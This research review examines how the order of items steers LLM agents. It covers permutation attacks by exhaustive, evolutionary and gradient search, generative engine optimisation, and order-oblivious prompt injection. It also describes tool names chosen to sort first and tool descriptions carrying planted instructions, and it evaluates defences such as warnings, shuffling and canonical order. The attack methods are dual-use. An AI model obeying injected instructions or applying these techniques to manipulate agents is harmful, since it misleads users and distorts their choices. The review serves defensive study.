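The EU's Digital Markets Act already restricts how the largest platforms rank products and services. Under Article 6(5), companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers may not favour their own products and services over similar ones from third parties in ranking, or in the crawling and indexing that feed it. They must also apply "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" to ranking. The Act's definition of ranking covers results presented by any technology, so it should include a text list sent to an agent as well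 as a page designed for people.

A gatekeeper that learned which position an agent favours and reserved it for its own products would therefore probably break the rule, and the Commission wouldn't need to prove that the platform colluded with anyone. Selling that position to other companies is a harder case, because if every seller can buy it on the same published terms, the platform isn't favouring its own products. It is debatable whether those terms are unfair just because the shopper's agent is easily swayed by list position.

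The rule also governs only how a platform treats products. Even if a gatekeeper ranked two nearly identical kettles by an honest and public criterion, an agent with a strong position bias would still send almost all the sales to one of them. Smaller tool directories and agent frameworks are unlikely to be gatekeepers, so Article 6(5) wouldn't restrict how they order their lists.

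## How does an attacker find an order that works, and when is there none?

An attacker who controls the order still has to find one that produces the choice they want. Moafi and Vashagh tested all 24 orders of four items 30 times each, which took 720 runs. Eight items have 40,320 orders, so the same test would take about 1.2 million runs, and ten items would take about 109 million.

These totals make long lists look safer than they are, because the attacker needs only one order that works. If a share q of all orders works, the chance of finding at least one in n random tries is 1 − (1 − q)^n. When 5% of orders work, 59 tries give a 95% chance of success, regardless of the list's length. When one order in a thousand works, it takes about 3,000 tries for the same chance. An attacker may also be able to narrow the search. If only the choice of first item matters, a list of ten has just ten cases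 to test.

### Searching by trial and error

The simplest method is exhaustive search, which tries every order. Zong, Yu and colleagues used it on multiple-choice questions in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023). They counted a question as wrong if any order of the answer options led the model to a wrong answer. On MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions, this cut Llama2-7B's accuracy from 45.8% to 11.2% when the prompt included worked examples, and from 40.9% to 6.2% when it didn't. GPT-3.5-turbo, the strongest model in the test, fell from 64.8% to 40.4%.

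On a set of science questions, it took an average of 8 orders to turn a correct answer from Llama2-7B into a wrong one, and 17 for Llama2-70B. These averages seem to count an answer that stayed correct in every order as taking 24 orders. If so, the answers that changed took about five orders with either model. The larger model did better because 64% of its correct answers stayed correct in every order, compared with 17% for the smaller one.

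With more items, an attacker can search by querying repeatedly, keeping the most harmful order found so far and trying variations on it. An evolutionary search, for example, starts with a few orders, keeps the best ones, and makes new ones by combining parts of two orders or swapping two items within one.

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) ran a search of up to 128 queries per question on Jev, a commercial model that returns a decision and a probability instead of text. Reordering the answer options changed 2.4% of Jev's correct decisions, while reordering the evidence on questions that required combining several facts changed 72%. A single reordering of the evidence without a search changed 8%, so most of the effect came from searching. The evidence test covered only 25 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 72% figure runs from 33% to 100%.

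A successful search for an evidence order took a median of 107 queries. An attacker without a copy of the agent would have to send those queries to the real one, and somebody might notice a hundred nearly identical requests. The attacker may be able to avoid this by searching on a different model. When Hu and colleagues gave the orders they had found for Jev to eight open models, between 6% and 50% of the models' correct decisions changed, though some would probably have changed under random orders too.

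### Searching with gradients

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the probability of an answer. The attacker can then tell which way to adjust the input without guessing. But two items either swap places or stay where they are, so an order can't change by a small amount.

In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a way to use gradients anyway. They asked models questions about tables and rearranged the rows and columns, leaving the header row at the top. A table with n rows and m columns has n! × m! layouts, so one with eight of each has about 1.6 billion. They removed questions whose answers depended on the layout, such as those about the last row.

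Their method represents an order as a grid of weights. For a table with rows A, B and C, the grid might look like this:

| Place in the table | Row A | Row B | Row C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The weights in each row and column of the grid add up to one. In a real order, every weight would be 0 or 1, but this grid puts in first place a blend that is 80% row B. A table with blended rows can't be written as text, but a model can still process it because the model converts text into lists of numbers, which the attacker can mix in any proportion.

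The search then works as follows:

1. Start with one grid of adjustable numbers for the rows and another for the columns. Make all the numbers positive, then rescale the rows and columns of each grid in turn until they add up to one.
2. Blend the table's contents according to the grids, run the model, and calculate the loss L, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability.
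3. Use the gradient to adjust the numbers in the direction that raises the loss.
4. After 20 rounds, replace each grid with the real order closest to it. For the grid above, that is B, A, C.

A blend could confuse the model without resembling any real layout. To discourage such blends, the search subtracts an entropy penalty, maximising L − λ₁H(Dᵣ) − λ₂H(D꜀). Dᵣ and D꜀ are the row and column grids, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalty. The entropy H is zero when every weight is 0 or 1. The search took about ten seconds per question on one A100 graphics chip. PEARL, a method for training models to resist harmful orderings, uses a similar technique to find them.

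Dong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 score each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matched a reference answer. These are average scores on questions about Wikipedia tables:

| Model | Original layout | One random layout | Worst of 20 random layouts | Evolutionary search | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
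| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 | – |

Gradient search did the most damage, but one random shuffle caused more than half of the largest drop for each model. An attacker who only wants worse answers may therefore not need to search. For a random shuffle to hurt this much, the original layouts must have been unusually helpful. People tend to put names in the first column and sort the rows sensibly, and the models may also have seen some of these tables during training.

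Rearranging columns usually did more harm than rearranging rows. The software writes the table out row by row, so moving a column changes the text of every row, while moving a row leaves its text intact.

Gradient search needs the model's weights, so the researchers couldn't use it on Gemini or GPT-4o. It can work without the correct answer. A version that only pushed the model away from its original output lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score to 0.26, nearly as far as the main version did.

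In all these searches, any wrong answer counted as a success, so the results don't measure steering. An attacker could adapt these methods to search for orders that make a chosen option more likely. In ChronosAttack, an adaptive attacker raised one model's target rate from 0% to 60%, which is better evidence that such a search can work.

### How chance makes the worst order look worse

Suppose the order makes no difference, and a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each time, independently of its other attempts. The chance that it is right under all 24 orders is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. A researcher who looked only at the worst order for each question would report that an attack had cut accuracy from 90% to 8%, even though running the same order 24 times would have produced the same drop.

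Real errors aren't independent, because some questions are harder than others. If a model always gets 80% of questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the rest, its average accuracy is also 90%, but its worst-case score over 24 runs is 80%. Researchers therefore can't tell from average accuracy how much of a worst-case drop is due to chance. They need a baseline that repeats one order as many times as there are orders.

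Zong and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by taking whichever option the model gave the highest probability, which removes the randomness of sampling. When they did sample answers, Llama2-70B's worst-case score on MMLU fell from 33.2% without sampling to 12.6% at temperature 0.5 and 0.0% at temperature 1.5, although its ordinary accuracy at 1.5 was still 17.7%. They take this as a sign that their finding holds for other ways of generating answers. The extra drop more likely occurred because sampling gave the model 24 chances to make a random mistake, one for each order of the options.

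They also stress that many models scored below 25%, but that is the chance level for answering a four-option question in a single order. Someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never be right under all 24 orders, so the appropriate chance level is close to zero. Their test with two options is more convincing. A guesser would be right under both orders 25% of the time, but Llama2-7B was right only 8.2% of the time, which suggests that it often chose the same position after the options were swapped.

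An attacker can be fooled in the same way. Suppose an agent picks the attacker's option 20% of the time under every order, and the attacker tests all 24 orders with 30 runs each. The best order will show a target rate of about 35% on average, purely by luck. When the attacker then uses that order, the rate will go back to 20%. Anyone who searches for an order should choose it using one set of trials and measure its effect on new ones.

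After each search, Hu and colleagues sent the chosen order to Jev three more times and counted a success only if at least two of the three decisions were wrong. When they sent the original requests again, only 0.17% of the decisions were wrong. So their 72% figure isn't the result of a lucky search, though it is uncertain because of the small number of questions.

The results for tables are harder to judge without a same-order baseline. Gradient search depends less on luck because it selects layouts by calculated probabilities instead of sampled answers. For the two open models, the worst of 20 random layouts scored only slightly below a single random layout, so luck probably didn't add much there either. Luck could explain more of GPT-4o's fall from 0.78 to 0.65.

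The same-order baseline matters for newer models too. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten models rate the sentiment of 200 sentences from film reviews on a numbered scale. At temperature 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 10.5% of its ratings when the researchers reversed the scale and none when they reran the same prompt. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 9.5% and 7.5%, a difference small enough to be chance, as it was for three other models. Reversing the scale also changed what each number meant, so even the clear differences aren't purely effects of order.

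### A test in which order made no detectable difference

Usman compared the power to select evidence with the power to order it. Agents read 50 short posts about remote work, five at a time, and reacted to each one. They then recommended a company policy, which Usman scored as 0 for a full return to the office, 1 for hybrid work and 2 for remote-first.

To test selection, Usman gave some agents 40 posts in favour of office work and others 40 in favour of remote work, and added 10 neutral posts to each set. To test order, Usman gave all the agents the same 20 pro-office, 20 pro-remote and 10 neutral posts, with either the pro-office or the pro-remote posts at the end. Usman ran each version 50 times.

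| Model | Effect of selecting one-sided posts | Effect of reordering the same posts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.68 (0.54 to 0.80) | 0.06 (0 to 0.14) |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers measure how far the average recommendation moved towards office work, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For Llama, selection changed 34 of 50 recommendations from remote-first to hybrid. The effect of 0.06 amounts to about three recommendations and was not statistically significant (p = 0.50 after correction for multiple tests).

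Gemma chose hybrid work in all 300 trials and in all 50 runs without any posts. Because the posts never changed its choice, we can't conclude that they had the same influence in every order.

Llama's result has a similar weakness. In the selection test, it recommended remote-first work in 50 out of 50 runs when given a balanced set of posts. The order test used the same balance, so Llama was probably far from changing its recommendation before Usman reordered the posts. A tougher test would have reordered a set with enough office posts to split the recommendations evenly. The experiment also compared only two kinds of order and didn't search for a harmful one. It is good evidence that selection was much more powerful than putting one side last, but it doesn't prove that no order would have worked.

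Usman also gave 45 one-sided documents to agents running three versions of GPT-5.6, and found no significant shift in any of six decisions. Reordering those documents would be unlikely to have a larger effect. But ChronosAttack's adaptive attacker steered one of the three versions, GPT-5.6 Terra, on a different task. The same model can therefore be easier to steer on some decisions than on others.

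### Why the gap between options matters

A simple model can account for most of these results. Suppose an agent chooses between the attacker's option and its strongest rival. Let g be the rival's lead on content alone, and b the advantage of the favoured position. If the agent always picks the option with the higher total for content and position, the attacker can win only when b is greater than g.

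Real agents' choices are partly random, so the lead and the advantage change the probability of each choice. A standard way to represent this is the formula that the ACES researchers used for shopping, reduced to two options. The attacker's option then has a target rate of 1 / (1 + e^(g − b)) in the favoured position and 1 / (1 + e^(g + b)) when the rival is there. With b = 1, the results are:

| Rival's lead (g) | Target rate with the rival favoured | Target rate with the attacker's option favoured | Gain |
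|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 1 | 12% | 50% | 38 points |
| 3 | 2% | 12% | 10 points |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 points |

Position is worth the same amount in every row, but it matters much more when the options are close. This would explain why position almost always decided between two matched reviews, while swapping real pages had an average effect of zero in CITECHOICE's follow-up test.

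Several experiments suggest that close decisions are easier to change. *Bits or permutations?* cites a conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested decision models similar to Jev and found that shuffling the options changed more than a third of answers when the model's certainty was below 0.8, but only 7% when it was at least 0.999. In lists of 20 options, at least 90% of the changes involved one of the model's top three choices. The attacker's option therefore usually has to be one of the model's top choices already, which Cedar wasn't in the courier example. The models' certainty also fell as the number of options grew, which helps explain why longer lists can be more sensitive to order.

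Large gaps also produce ceilings, where order appears to have no effect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out that accuracy limits how many answers can change. If a model's answer to a question changes with the order, it must be wrong under at least one order. A model that averages 98% accuracy over four orders can therefore change its answers on at most 8% of questions, so a test on easy questions will make almost any accurate model look robust.

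*Bits or permutations?* (2026) also describes a study in which Tamba tested four commercial models on every order of the answer options. Position bias was detectable only when the models' accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, a model answers almost every question correctly, so order has little room to affect its accuracy. The lower limit is harder to explain, because when questions are hard for a model, many of its decisions should be close. Perhaps the model is often wrong with high confidence, or its random errors hide the effect.

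Models can differ in both g and b. One may have a stronger position bias than another, or favour a different position. Two models with the same bias can also differ in how closely they rate the options, so an order that changes one model's decision may not change the other's.

The gap can also explain why small advantages sometimes have a large combined effect. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, searching over rows alone lowered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's score from 0.48 to 0.46, searching over columns alone lowered it to 0.43, and searching over both lowered it to 0.29. If neither change overcomes the correct answer's lead alone but the two together do, an attacker who tests them separately could wrongly conclude that reordering can't change the decision.

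Zong and colleagues argue that their attack involves more than a preference for certain positions. In one example, they swapped two wrong options and left the correct one last, and a Llama 2 model switched from the correct answer to the wrong option that was now first. But a fixed advantage for first place could explain this, because it could make the model choose the option moved there over the correct answer.

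Their other evidence doesn't fit the simple model as well. They tried PriDe, which estimates a model's general preference for each answer letter and corrects for it. This should have helped considerably if a fixed preference were the main cause, but Llama2-7B's worst-case score rose only from 6.2% to 6.4%. GPT-5.4 nano's preference for the first tool also reversed when the descriptions changed. The advantage of a position therefore seems to depend partly on what the items contain, so an attacker can't measure a model's preferred position once and rely on it for every decision.

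## What does order add to ranking manipulation and prompt injection?

Most people who want to influence an agent can't touch the ranker, but they can publish a web page, post a review or list a tool. Unlike the order-only adversary, they control some of the words and have to hope for a good position. They succeed only if the agent reads their text and the text then sways it:

chance of success = (chance that the agent reads the text) × (chance that the text sways the agent once read)

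Order affects both factors. It determines which items survive the top-k cut-off, and it can make a surviving item more or less persuasive.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a mediocre water filter, and an agent reads the top five search results before recommending one. The company's page reaches the top five in 10% of searches, and in a third of those it comes first. The agent recommends the filter 30% of the time when the page comes first and 15% of the time when it ranks lower, an average of 20%. The agent therefore recommends the filter in 10% × 20% = 2% of all searches.

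The company can rewrite the page to rank higher, to persuade better, or both. Suppose rewriting it to rank higher gets it into the top five in 60% of searches, and it is again first in a third of those. Rewriting it to persuade better raises its chance of winning to 90% when it is first and 60% when it is lower, an average of 70%.

| Attack | Agent reads the page | Page sways the agent | Success |
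|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Rewrite to rank higher | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Rewrite to persuade | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Rewrite for both | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Put the original page first | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Put the rewritten page first | 100% | 90% | 90% |

In this example, someone who controls the order gets more from the original page than the company gets from either kind of rewriting alone. Most of that gain comes from ensuring the agent reads the page. Moving the page from an average position to first place adds only 10 points.

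An attack works only if the attacker's text reaches the model and then influences it, so an attack that does very well at one step can still fail at the other. Most experiments put the text in front of the model, which sets the chance of the first step at 100%. The success rate in practice is their reported rate multiplied by the chance that the text reaches the model, which is usually unknown.

### Writing content to rise in AI rankings

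In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests of whether an attacker could raise a product's rank in AI search by adding text to its page. They collected real product pages in 50 categories, gave a model eight pages from one category, and asked it to recommend products. A product's rank was its position in the model's answer, so a shopper or another agent reading the answer would see higher-ranked products first.

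In each category, the researchers picked the product with the lowest average rank and added text to the top of its page. A second model wrote several versions of this text, tested each one on the recommending model, and refined the best. With GPT-4 Turbo, the product rose by an average of 5.0 places out of eight, or 83% of the way to the top, and with Llama 3 70B it rose by 6.0. The text written for GPT-4 Turbo also raised products by 2.9 places on a search model from Perplexity.

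Every model also tended to rank products higher when their pages came earlier in the context. Pfrommer and colleagues shuffled the pages, so this didn't distort their results, but a real attacker would have to accept whatever position the search engine gave their page. They also assumed that the search engine would return the altered page, and they offer only preliminary evidence that their text left it about as easy to find as before.

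Many sellers now edit their pages to do well in AI search, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). These edits can be honest. *SCI-Defense* (2026) notes that even a GEO attack doesn't have to contain an instruction, so a filter for prompt injection may miss it. It also cites the original GEO research, which raised a source's visibility by up to about 40% by adding things like quotations and statistics.

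Later tests found much smaller benefits from rewriting. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, attribute the difference to the original measure, which counted how many words an answer devoted to a source. They measured how early the answer cited it instead, and compared rewriting a document with moving it to the front of the context. These are the average gains in places with GPT-4o mini:

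| Type of document | Moved to first place | Best rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Retail products | 2.77 | 0.36 |
| Video games | 1.89 | 0.24 |
| Books | 1.60 | 0.14 |
| Web pages | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| News articles | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Debate sources | 1.54 | 0.32 |

Moving a document to first place helped significantly in all six cases, while rewriting it helped significantly in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and document type. The best retail rewrite moved 26% of products up the ranking, moved 13% down and left 61% in place, so part of its effect cancelled out. Its benefit also shrank as more sellers used it, because they competed for the same places.

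The comparison probably overstates how much the model prefers the first document. A model that cites documents in the order it reads them would produce a large gain here, even if it relied on all of them equally. The CITECHOICE experiments showed that moving a document up can have little effect on whether an agent cites it.

Deliberate attacks can do better than ordinary rewriting. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, compared 15 ways of editing an item's description to raise its position in a ranking made by a language model. They used 729 items and averaged out the effect of order by taking each item's median rank over ten shuffled lists. To compare lists of different lengths, they divided the places gained by the most an item could gain:

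gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)

The strongest method was a search that repeatedly tested new text on the ranker, much like the one Pfrommer and colleagues used. With Llama-3.1-8B, it gained an average of 0.179, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and moved 24% of the items into first place. The best general rewrite, made without querying the ranker, gained 0.125. Methods that used the ranker's own weights gained at most 0.031 without access to the exact ranking prompt.

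An edit that makes a language model rank a page higher can also make the page harder to find. Nimase and colleagues also tested a conventional ranker that scores each item separately against the query. Adding quotations raised an item by about 0.9 places in a list of ten with Llama, but lowered it by about as much with the conventional ranker. If a search system uses a ranker like this to choose what the model reads, the quotations could push the page below the cut-off, lowering the first factor even though they raise the second.

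GEO-Bench also shows that the choice of test can inflate an attack's measured effect. The texts from one published method had an average gain of 0.25 under that method's own test and 0.05 under the shared one. The shared test shuffled the lists, but it also changed the query wording, the list format and the model's input template, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from order.

If many sellers keep rewriting their pages, rank may become a worse guide to quality, giving agents less reason to trust it even if nobody has tampered with the ranker. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds in which documents were rewritten to resemble the ones a language model ranked highest. In all six subject areas, resemblance to the winners became less correlated with quality, as judged by a separate model. The correlation was already weak, and for web pages it fell from 0.20 to 0.10.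 When the rewriting targeted random features instead, which was tested in three areas, the correlation fell less or not at all.

### What happens after the agent reads the page

Chen and colleagues assumed success on the first factor and measured the second. Their software inserted the attacker's pages at the top of real search results, then checked whether the agent recommended the attacker's product or service. They tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology.

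The attacks succeeded in 0% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% with GPT-5.4 mini and 31.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. The type of attack mattered as much as the model, and agents were much better at ignoring commands than at spotting false evidence. Instructions hidden in a page succeeded 0.3% of the time on average, compared with 14.2% for a single page that posed as an official source and 37.2% for a set of three pages that cited one another.

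In a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers varied the number of attacking pages and their position. One page recommending the product succeeded 39% of the time, two apparently independent pages 55%, and three 77%. Adding copies of the same page made little difference. Placing the three pages at the top, middle or bottom of the results made no significant difference either.

In this test, then, order had no detectable effect on the second factor, but it would still affect the first. Suppose that each page has a 60% chance of reaching the agent, independently of the others. An attacker with one page succeeds in 60% × 39% = 23% of cases. With three pages, the number that get through varies:

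| Pages the agent reads | Chance | Success if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 39% | 11.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 55% | 23.8% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 77% | 16.6% |

The total is about 52%. Extra pages help the attacker because at least one is more likely to get through and several are more convincing together. An adversary who controlled the ranking could let all three through and reach 77%, even though which page comes first doesn't seem to affect the model.

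An attack that rarely works on one kind of decision may still work often on another. When Chen and colleagues asked which add-on skill an agent should install, GPT-5.4 mini recommended the attacker's invented skill in all ten cases. One possible reason is that the model's training covered established products in the main test but provided little to compare with an unfamiliar skill.

### An injection that works in any order

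An attacker who plants an instruction often doesn't know where it will appear. A malicious product review might be the first of a hundred that a model summarises, or the sixtieth. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025, accepted by the NDSS 2026 security conference) presents an attack designed for this situation. The attacker controls the words of one item but not the order of the items, the reverse of the order-only attack.

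The attacker starts by having a model write stand-ins for the other reviews, which they may not be able to see. They then mix a draft of the malicious review with some of the stand-ins, shuffle them all, and calculate how unlikely the target model is to give the response they want. They repeat this for several shuffles and take the average, which the researchers call the order-oblivious loss:

L(x) = average over shuffles of [−log P(desired response | instruction and shuffled reviews, including x)]

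Here x is the malicious review and P is the probability that the model assigns to the desired response. The loss is low when the review works in most orders and high when it works only in last place. The attacker uses the model's gradients to find changes that should lower the loss. Because a few shuffles give only a rough estimate of the loss, the search keeps the best drafts and averages their scores over many rounds. Finally, the attacker tests these drafts on new stand-ins and picks the best one.

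Wang and colleagues tested the attack on seven open models, with one malicious item among 100 product reviews, 6 news articles or 10 Wikipedia passages. They counted how often each model gave the attacker's response across 50 random orders. To measure how much the shuffling contributed, they also tested a version that kept one fixed order while generating the malicious text, and another that kept the shuffling but used a simpler search.

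| Method | Reviews | News | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| One fixed order while writing | 90.8% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| Shuffling with a simpler search | 28.0% | 61.5% | 55.7% |

The better search contributed much more than the shuffling. Text written for a single order still worked in most other orders, so not knowing the order was a smaller obstacle than the paper's framing suggests. In some cases, though, writing the text for many orders made a much larger difference than the averages show. On news articles, Qwen-2.5-7B followed the text written for one order 40% of the time and the text written for many orders almost every time.

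The attack also worked on some models whose weights the attacker didn't have. Text written with five open models succeeded 24% of the time on GPT-4o. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacker could also see the probabilities GPT-4o gave to its most likely words, which took about 120,000 queries. The same text succeeded 87% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may resist the attack better. Most of those in Chen and colleagues' study almost completely ignored hidden instructions, although nobody had optimised those instructions against them.

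Shuffling the reviews wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker has already prepared for shuffling. Leaving out one review at random, repeating this 50 times and taking the majority response didn't help much either. The attack still succeeded 99.3% of the time, which isn't surprising, since a review chosen at random from a hundred is rarely the malicious one.

These figures also leave out the first factor, because the malicious item was always in the context. An attacker targeting a search-based system would still have to get it there. Text optimised to control a model may not resemble what users search for, and the researchers didn't test whether a search engine would return it.

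### Tool names that sort first

The position of an attacker's text can change how often an attack works, even when the agent always sees that text. Bounite and Iklassov found this using 400 cases from Agent Security Bench, a widely used set of tests for AI agents. In each case, the agent has two harmless tools and an attacker's tool whose description contains a planted instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool and the tool returns the output the attacker wanted.

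The benchmark's code stores the tool names in a Python set, which has no fixed order. The order in which the model sees them depends on a random number that Python picks each time it starts. Changing that number changed 14% of the outcomes for Llama-3.1-8B on average. Runs with the same number were identical, so the same-order baseline was zero. Across all seven models, there were 5,439 pairs of runs in which different numbers happened to put a case's tools in the same order, and the outcome never differed within a pair.

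Sorting the tools by name is an easy way to get the same order every time, but it would put the attacker's tool at one end of the list. All the attackers' tools have names like DiagnosisManipulation, while the harmless ones have lower-case names with underscores. Computers usually sort capital letters before lower-case ones, so sorting puts the attacker's tool first and reverse sorting puts it last.

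| Order of the tools | Successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Reverse-sorted, attacker's tool last | 29.5% |
| Random, average of 12 runs | 38.1% |
| Sorted, attacker's tool first | 48.2% |

Sorting the tools made 84 attacks succeed that failed in reverse order, and made only 9 fail that succeeded in reverse order. With sorted tools, the attack success rate was 6.5 to 18.8 percentage points higher on three of the seven models and changed by at most 2.5 points on the other four. All seven are open models of moderate size. Two commercial Gemini models gave different outcomes in 8–14% of cases when the researchers repeated identical runs, so they could not separate any effect of the random number from noise.

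An order effect this large can change which model looks safer. With reverse-sorted tools, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B had almost the same attack success rate, but with sorted tools Llama's was 12.6 points higher. It can also obscure whether a defence works. Repeating the user's task after each tool result seemed to cut Llama's attack success rate by 4.5 points in one pair of runs and 1.8 in another. The researchers could confirm a reduction, of 4.8 points, only after comparing eight random orders with and without the defence.

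Nobody designed the tool names in this benchmark to exploit sorting, but an attacker could choose a name that does. If a tool directory sorts by name, anyone who can name a tool has some control over the order. Checking the tool's description wouldn't reveal this, because the advantage comes from the first letter of its name.

Changing a tool's name and description can also make agents choose it more often, even when its position gives it no advantage. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used the groups of five equivalent tools from BiasBusters and shuffled the tools in each group, because an early trial found that Qwen 2.5 strongly preferred the first one. A model then rewrote one tool's name and description over ten rounds, using reports of how often agents had picked it. The tool's share of selections rose from about 20% to 82% with DeepSeek, 49% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and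 34% with Llama 3.1.

Part of this effect may come from words that imply a ranking. When Sneh and colleagues gave a model two tools that were identical except that one name ended in "1" and the other in "2", it picked them at very different rates. Shuffling such a list changes where the tools appear, but the numbers in their names still suggest an order. Having a model rewrite the descriptions in neutral language reduced the attack's success rate with DeepSeek from 82% to 49%, but that defence doesn't change the names.

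## Do warnings, shuffling and voting protect the decision?

A developer can try several defences without retraining the model: warn it to ignore order, put the items in a fixed order, shuffle them, or run the decision under several orders and take a vote. All of these except the warning can stop an attacker from choosing the order the model reads. But the model still has to read the items in some order, and that order may favour the attacker's option.

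### Warnings

Allouah and colleagues added a warning to their shopping agents' instructions that began "Do not be influenced by the position of the product." It went on to list what the agents should consider instead, such as price and ratings. In another version, they also told the agents that the user was price sensitive. Their fitted scores imply how far a seller in the top row could raise the price before losing the benefit of being there:

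| Model | No warning | Warning | Warning, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 75% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 23% | −3% |

The warning alone left most of the bias in place. Telling the agents what the user cared about helped much more, probably because a clear criterion leaves fewer close decisions. However, it only protected the user on price. Claude also gave ratings less weight, so being in the top row could make up for a rating 0.29 stars lower, compared with 0.18 stars under the warning alone. A platform would therefore find it easier to sell this agent a product with worse reviews.

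Usman tested a warning about the ranker. Seven open models read 45 one-sided documents about remote work and made six decisions, each scored from 0 to 2. Some runs began with the notice "An untrusted ranking system selected and ordered these documents", followed by advice to judge each claim on its merits. Without the notice, switching between pro-office and pro-remote documents moved the average decision by about 0.60 points. The notice reduced this shift by an average of only 0.025 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.28). All of the reduction came from one model, OLMo 3, and the average reduction across the other six was zero.

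Usman's documents steered the models by selection, so the result isn't a direct test of a warning about order. ChronosAttack is a closer test, because its agents were always instructed not to infer anything from arrival order, and the instruction didn't prevent the attack.

Asking a model to reason before answering can help more, at least when the question has a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option through all four positions in exam questions and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut the gap from 12.1 points to 2.7 for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points, and was 20.8 with the same prompt in Chinese.

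Reasoning may help less when each option has different merits. On ChronosAttack's software release task, the fixed attack raised how often GPT-5.6 Terra chose the target by 83 percentage points with reasoning off and by 37 with reasoning set to low. But in the natural order, Terra already chose the target more often with reasoning than without it (57% against 17%), which left less room for an increase. On the tree-planting task, the mutual information between order and choice was slightly higher with reasoning on.

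### A canonical order

A canonical order prevents an attacker from choosing the order, as long as the attacker can't influence the rule that sets it. Moafi and Vashagh tested this with their barrier, which waits for every tool result and then presents them in the natural order. Under the barrier, Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the attacker's option in 60% of tree-planting trials, compared with 37% in the natural order without a defence.

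The reports came in the same order in both cases, so the order can't explain the difference. The change of format may have affected the decision, since the undefended agent read one report per turn and noted a provisional choice after each, while the barrier put all four reports into a single prompt. The difference could also be due to chance, since the figures are 18 and 11 trials out of 30, and the gap was smaller in the main experiment (53% against 47%). It makes sense for a developer to measure what an agent decides with the barrier in place before assuming that its decisions haven't changed.

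A canonical order also keeps favouring the same options. If a tool directory always lists the same weather service first, an agent that favours the first tool will favour that service in every close decision. A model update can change which options benefit, as it did when Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row of products to favouring the top, so even an order that seemed harmless needs testing again with each new version.

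The sorting rule can itself be a weakness, as it was with the name-sorted tools in Agent Security Bench. Sneh and colleagues told their attacking model to pick names that "suggest superiority" and could just as easily have asked for names that sort early.

An attacker who writes one of the items can defeat sorting by a hash of each item's text. Nobody can tell from reading an item where it will land, but the attacker can keep rewording it until its hash sorts first. In a list of ten, a few dozen attempts will usually be enough. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this, because the attacker can no longer calculate the result. With a fixed key, though, the same items still come first every time. Changing the key for each decision avoids that, but it is effectively the same as shuffling the items.

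### Shuffling

An attacker who controls the order can use whichever one gives the highest target rate. Shuffling replaces that maximum with an average over all n! orders of n items:

target rate after shuffling = (1/n!) × the sum of the target rates under every order

In the courier example, Birch won under three of the six orders, so shuffling would cut the target rate of an attacker promoting Birch from 100% to 50%. But Birch never won in the natural order, so shuffling would give it half the contracts even without an attack.

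Qwen3 showed a similar pattern on the tree-planting task. The attacker's target was the option the equity report favoured, and Qwen3 chose it in about half of the 24 orders. It never chose the target in the natural order, which put the equity report first. The adaptive attacker raised the target rate to 97%. Shuffling lowered it to 40%, still far above the natural rate of zero. In a separate set of 30 trials, the rate with shuffling was 23%.

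Moafi and Vashagh judge a defence by whether it keeps the target rate at its natural level, and by that standard shuffling failed here. But the natural order was only the order in which four simulated tools finished, and none of the options was correct. It's hard to see why a choice that depends on which tool is fastest deserves protection. Shuffling did meet the main security goal, since the attacker gained nothing by reordering the reports.

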